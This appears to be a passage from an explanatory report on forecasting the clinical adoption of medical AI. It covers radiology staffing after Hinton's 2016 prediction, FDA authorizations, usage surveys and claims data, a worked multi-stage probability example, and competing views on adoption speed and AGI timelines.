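Gringras and Salahshoor stress that how far a tested model lags behind the frontier (the best available models) doesn't measure how wrong a study's conclusions are. They didn't repeat any of the tests with newer models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change. A model ten points higher on the index might solve a task that the older one failed, do no better, or easily solve a task that the older one also solved easily. A paper on an old model can also be exactly what a hospital needs if it still uses that model.

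The index is a single number, so it can't represent every ability, and a model that specializes in one field may score low overall but be excellent in that field. Developers can also train models to do well on popular benchmarks. However, the gap was still positive and growing when Gringras and Salahshoor used two other rankings of models.

They estimate that their search found only about 60% of the relevant papers on the topics they checked. The papers they missed seem to have used models that were at least as far behind, so including them probably wouldn't have narrowed the gap.

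### How one paper can be wrong in both directions

A paper can understate what current AI can do and still overstate how ready AI is for use. Suppose a team reports in a 2026 paper that GPT-4o correctly diagnosed 85% of written cases.

| What the team did | Likely effect on readers |
|---|---|
| Tested a model from 2024 | They underestimate current models |
| Left the model without web search | They underestimate what it could do with better tools |
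| Used tidy written cases | They overestimate how it would do with real patients |
| Tested the model without a doctor or patient using it | They overestimate the help people would get from it |
| Reported only average accuracy | They can't tell how often it makes dangerous errors |

These errors don't cancel out, because the first two affect how well a model can answer the questions, while the rest affect whether good answers would lead to good care. A newer model might get 95% of the same cases right, but that score would be weak evidence of how well it would handle a patient who forgets to mention a symptom.

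The chatbots that Bean and colleagues tested are now old, but on their own they already named a relevant condition so often that a perfect model could do only about five percentage points better. People using the chatbots did far worse than the chatbots alone, and only another study with users could show whether a perfect model would help them.

Few studies of language models in medicine provide that kind of evidence. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a review by Chen and colleagues (2026), which found that only 19 of 4,609 papers evaluating such models in clinical medicine were prospective randomized trials. Researchers could easily update many of the other papers by running the same questions through a current model. That would bring the results up to date, but it wouldn't show whether a hospital's doctors make better decisions with the model than without it.

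## Forecasting adoption from published results

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, quotes him as adding, "It might be ten years". Both deadlines have passed, so this is a rare forecast about AI in a safety-critical job that anyone can check.

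### Radiologists ten years later

US hospitals still can't find enough radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years and that their average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% between 2016 and 2025, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Mousa notes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that training programs offered a record 1,208 places in 2025.

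Roughly half of these radiologists use AI in some way, according to *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an opinion article in AuntMinnie. The article quotes the head of New York City's public hospitals as saying that AI could already replace a great many radiologists, but disputes that claim.

Gans, an economist who heard Hinton's 2016 prediction in person, separates it from the advice that came with it. The prediction was about what AI would be able to do, and Hinton said in 2025 that he meant only image analysis. Even in that narrow sense, the prediction had not come true by 2021, and whether it has now is debatable. AI matches or beats radiologists at detecting many individual conditions, but most products look for one condition in one type of scan. About 60% of them concern stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of US imaging.

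The advice was bad either way, because radiology training often takes five or six years. A doctor who started in 2016 would have finished in the early 2020s, during a shortage of radiologists.

Some simple arithmetic shows why better image reading alone wouldn't have ended the profession. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as supervising scans and advising other doctors. Suppose AI had taken over all the interpretation in 2018. Radiologists' case loads then grew by 25% by early 2025, so

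radiologists needed = 1.25 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.80 of the original number

Hospitals would have needed 20% fewer radiologists. A 56% rise in scans would have cancelled that saving. Imaging per insured American grew by 60% from 2000 to 2008, while hospitals were replacing film with faster digital systems. The calculation assumes that radiologists' other tasks grow in step with the number of scans, and it wouldn't apply to those who work remotely and do little except read images.

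US payment and insurance rules also protected radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. Hospitals would therefore have kept their radiologists even if AI had read every scan perfectly, so the number of radiologists is weak evidence of how well AI reads scans.

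### Authorized, bought, used or replacing staff

Hinton's advice assumed that AI able to do a job would replace the people who do it. A product usually has to be authorized, bought and regularly used before it can replace anyone, and the figures for these three stages differ greatly.

The FDA had authorized 1,357 AI devices by December 5, 2025 (Lunde, 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*) and over 1,600 by September 2026 (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). Authorization only allows a company to sell a device. US law doesn't require it for administrative tools and some software that advises doctors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The report also found no sign, as of June, that the FDA had authorized any device based on generative AI.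 Counting authorizations therefore misses the chatbots that many doctors use.

Surveys of purchasing give almost any answer, depending on the question:

- 75% of 120 US health systems used at least one AI application in 2026, up from 59% in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*.
- 31.5% of 2,174 US hospitals used generative AI built into their patient records in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.
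- About 30% of health systems ran generative AI at scale in selected areas and 2% ran it across the whole organization, according to a Deloitte report cited by HIT Consultant (2026).

A health system with one scheduling tool would count toward the 75%. It would tell a forecaster nothing about whether AI reads scans there.

Doctors' survey answers need similar care. The headline figure in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* is 81%, but this includes the 9% of doctors who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered. The other 72% had at least one use for AI in their practice, most often involving reading or writing documents.

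| Use in practice | 2024 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Summarizing patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Use of AI to help with diagnosis, the subject of many papers, grew by five percentage points, while its use for research summaries tripled. Some specialists are well ahead of this average. About 47% of 215 breast radiologists had adopted AI for detecting cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*. Antonopoulos reports that 91% of radiologists in a network of 20 imaging centers had used its AI tools, and that reports on injury X-rays were ready 33% sooner. But such surveys may count someone who has tried a tool twice as a user.

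Insurance claims are a stricter measure, because they record use for a specific patient. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, looked for AI billing codes in the records of almost 16 million privately insured US adults. Doctors used the software for 8,272 of them between 2018 and 2023, or about one in 1,900. Use grew from 335 services in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023, but three-quarters of all services were for one test that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan.

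Under Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65, the number of patients receiving AI-enabled care rose from 2,582 in 2018 to 104,769 in 2023, according to Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*. Some of that growth may have come from a clinical trial at the Mayo Clinic. Radiologists often aren't paid for using AI. In 2023 they billed Medicare for 53,586 AI services, and it paid for 17,014, or about a third, according to Morton's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*.

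Claims data miss any AI that has no billing code, such as software built into a scanner or paid for from the hospital's own budget, and they stop in 2023. True use is therefore well above one patient in 1,900. Still, the gap between that figure and 75% is so large that two forecasters could disagree widely about "adoption" simply because they are counting different things.

### Adoption ahead of the evidence

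Hospitals sometimes adopt technology before there is good evidence for it. In the 1990s, companies developed software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and it did well in early trials. The FDA approved it in 1998. In 2001 Medicare began paying radiologists extra for using it, about $7 per screening mammogram, and by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of US mammograms.

The software turned out to be a disappointment. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, seven of which adopted it. Those seven performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer than before. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018, many years after the first bad results. A forecaster in 2001 would have learned more about the software's future from Medicare's payment rules than from its accuracy. (The MASAI trial tested a far more capable system.)

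Epic's first sepsis model also spread to hundreds of hospitals before a critical outside test appeared. Sales still commonly come before such tests. Of the 1,357 authorized devices, Lunde could link only 34 (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, and only three had evidence on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Database searches miss some trials, so these numbers are probably too low. Even if five times as many devices had such a trial, most would have reached the market without one.

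A forecaster therefore has to predict separately whether a system will be deployable and whether people will use it even if it isn't.

### A forecasting procedure

A published result can still be a good starting point for a forecast. The procedure below combines the evidence on inflated scores and on the obstacles that follow publication.

1. **State the job, the place, the event and the date.** "AI will transform radiology" can't be wrong. "By the end of 2031, this hospital group will use this product on at least half of its emergency brain scans" can.
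2. **Find the stage of evidence reached.** The evidence has to cover the version on sale. If the paper tested an older model, someone may need to repeat the test.
3. **Correct the score.** Look for leaked answers, a favorable time window, a weak baseline and a small test set. Then recalculate the false alarms for the number of ill patients at the site.
4. **Estimate the chance of passing each remaining stage, and the time it would take.**
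5. **Treat authorization, liability, payment and integration as stages too.** In the American Medical Association's survey, doctors ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory steps that would make them more likely to adopt AI.
6. **Multiply the chances and add up the times.**

The third step has no standard discount. The average drop in AUROC at a new hospital is small, but some models drop far more. A paper with clear leakage may deserve no credit until somebody repeats the test without the leakage.

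The fourth step is the hardest because good base rates are rare. Counts of studies at each stage are a poor substitute, because many teams never tried to reach the next stage. Following a group of models over time is better, as Arshi and colleagues did with older statistical models. They found that at least 16% were in clinical use, which is probably the best available starting point for a medical model when the forecaster knows nothing else about it.

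### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A company has a system that alerts radiologists to bleeding in brain scans. Its paper reports 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity on a balanced set of scans, and the system has passed one external validation on stored records. The question is whether one hospital group will use the system on at least half of its emergency brain scans.

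The forecaster first lowers both sensitivity and specificity to 90%, because the group's scanners are older than those in the paper. Only 5% of the group's scans show a bleed, so out of 1,000 scans, the system would catch 45 of the 50 bleeds and raise 95 false alarms. About 32% of its alarms would be right, compared with 95% in the paper's balanced test. The group's radiologists say they could accept that, so the system has a reasonable chance of succeeding in a silent trial.

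| Remaining stage | Chance of passing, if reached | Average time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | 70% | 6 months | 3 months |
| Randomized trial | 60% | 24 months | 12 months |
| Authorization | 80% | 12 months | 6 months |
| Contract, including liability and payment | 60% | 6 months | 3 months |
| Integration and routine use | 70% | 12 months | 6 months |

The chance of passing all five stages is

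0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.14

No single stage looks hopeless, yet the system has only a 14% chance of ever reaching routine use in these hospitals. The average total time is five years. If the times are independent, the standard deviation of the total is the square root of the sum of the squares, which is about 15 months. Treating the total as normally distributed gives the chance of meeting a deadline:

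chance of use by the deadline = 0.14 × chance that the total time is short enough

The next table also shows the results if the randomized trial takes an average of six months instead of 24, with a standard deviation of three months, or if the hospitals skip the trial.

| | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stages as above | 1% | 7% | 14% |
| Six-month randomized trial | 4% | 14% | 14% |
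| No randomized trial | 12% | 23% | 24% |

A faster trial doubles the five-year forecast but doesn't change the ten-year forecast, because the system is still just as likely to fail. To raise the ten-year forecast, the company would have to improve the system or remove an obstacle.

Skipping the trial raises every forecast, partly because a good system would arrive sooner. But the forecaster gave the system a 40% chance of failing that trial. About 9 of the 16 percentage points added to the five-year forecast come from cases in which the hospitals would be using a system that a trial would have rejected, as does essentially all of the increase in the ten-year forecast. This is roughly what happened with the mammography software.

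The example also shows why forecasts about one paper and forecasts about a whole field can both be right. If 20 companies had similar products and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would reach routine use is

1 − (1 − 0.14)²⁰ = 0.95

Rival products face the same regulators and insurers, so their chances of adoption aren't independent, and the chance that at least one succeeds is lower than if they were. Still, someone who doubts that nearly any individual paper will lead to adoption could reasonably expect AI to be doing the job somewhere within ten years.

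### The case for slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who studied data leakage, make the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the use of those products. Hospitals and courts change slowly even when models improve quickly, because people and institutions need time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work before they saw much benefit.

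Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A company can release a flawed chatbot for writing party invitations and fix it later, but somebody has to find the rare failures in a system that controls radiation doses before it is released. Regulation adds more time, and they think much of that delay is justified.

Recent decisions by the FDA fit their account. Harrison.ai, an Australian company, had asked for a partial exemption from the 510(k) process for makers that already had a similar device on the market. In return, the makers would monitor their products after sale and train users. The FDA refused in September 2026 and kept its premarket review for four kinds of radiology AI, according to the Chinese-language news report *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026). The agency does let makers get a plan for future changes approved in advance and then make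 those changes without a new application.

The argument is less reliable for predicting how long adoption will take. Electricity required new wiring and machines, whereas a hospital can receive software within a day. The mammography software reached about three-quarters of US mammograms within 12 years of its approval, so even a heavily regulated field can adopt technology fairly quickly when someone pays for it. Adoption may also be faster for a model that can do thousands of tasks than it was for products that each did one narrow task.

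### The case for faster adoption

People can adopt general-purpose models without some of the usual steps. Epic built its sepsis model for one purpose, and hospitals had to connect it to their records. A doctor with a question about a drug can ask a chatbot. Nobody has to buy anything or sign a contract, which is probably one reason the use of AI for research summaries tripled so quickly. Lawyers have moved quickly too, judging by the survey of law firms' summer associates.

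Some of this use is in low-risk work, where Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect quick adoption. A better test of their view is a pilot in Utah that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes it in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, and oversight loosens in three steps:

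| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| 1–100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101–500 | Reviews decisions afterward |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

Testing the AI while it is in use could save years. If the physicians found no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three, and after 500 patients without one it could be 0.6%. That evidence may be enough for acne creams, where a serious error is unlikely to kill anyone, but it would be far too little for a drug such as warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding at the wrong dose. Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, but a clinician originally prescribed them.

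AI may also speed up the stages themselves, though some parts would be hard to compress.

| Stage | What AI could do faster | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Connect the data and analyze errors | Waiting for enough ill patients |
| Randomized trial | Find eligible patients and check their records | Waiting to see what happens to them |
| Authorization | Prepare the application | The regulator's decision |
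| Contract | Draft the terms | Agreeing on who pays for mistakes |
| Integration | Write the software that links systems | Changing how staff work |

The MASAI trial had to follow women for two years to count interval cancers, and more intelligence would not have made those cancers appear sooner. Many trials, however, are slow mainly because recruitment and paperwork are slow. Driverless taxis suggest that forecasts of slow adoption and of rapid adoption can both be partly right, since the cars spent many years in testing before their mileage grew quickly.

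### Timelines from laboratories and forecasters

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Shane Legg, another founder, gives a 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

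An outside panel was far more cautious. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

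The forecasts differ partly because they concern different milestones. Beating strong professionals in every such occupation is harder than reaching Legg's milestone, and slow progress in one occupation could delay it for years. The panel also answered in April and May, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Laboratory leaders should be taken seriously because they can see unreleased models, but they also benefit when investors and customers expect rapid progress.

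All of these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. In the worked example, a perfect system might raise the chances of passing the silent and randomized trials to nearly 100%. The chance of routine use would then be about 34%, because the system would still need authorization, a contract and integration. A forecaster who expects AGI by 2029 should therefore raise the estimate for that year a lot, but not to 100%.

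Very capable AI could change those later stages too, if hospitals and regulators came to trust it. Christoph Herpfer, an economist who studies health care, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most jobs are probably fairly safe in the medium run unless AI becomes able to do every task in them. People who expect AGI soon could agree with him and still conclude that radiologists' jobs are not safe.

### Observations that would favor each view

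Some popular evidence is consistent with both slow adoption in dangerous work and the early part of a rapid change. A further rise in the share of doctors who use chatbots to summarize research would be one example. More FDA authorizations would be another, since the number of authorized devices has grown for years without much effect on staffing.

Other observations would be more useful.

| Would favor faster adoption | Would favor slower adoption |
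|---|---|
| The FDA authorizes a generative AI device and lets the maker replace the underlying model under an approved plan | Each important model update still needs a new application |
| Malpractice insurers cover diagnoses that software makes alone | Insurers keep or widen their exclusions |
| Medicare pays for scans that no physician has read | A physician's final reading remains a condition of payment |
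| Utah extends its pilot to drugs that are dangerous at the wrong dose | The pilot stays with acne or ends |
| Hospitals handle more scans per radiologist without missing more disease | Case loads and the number of radiologists keep rising together |

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate generative AI devices. In its discussion paper, the agency suggests testing a device's competence on benchmarks, confirming the results in clinical use and matching later monitoring to the risk, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*.

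Among doctors who considered AI help with diagnosis relevant to their practice, 45% told the American Medical Association in early 2026 that they already used it or expected to by the end of the year. The next survey should check this forecast by asking the same group how many now use it. If the share is close to 45%, AI use in diagnosis is catching up with its use in paperwork. If the share has barely changed since early 2026, doctors were too optimistic about their own adoption, even when predicting only a year ahead.
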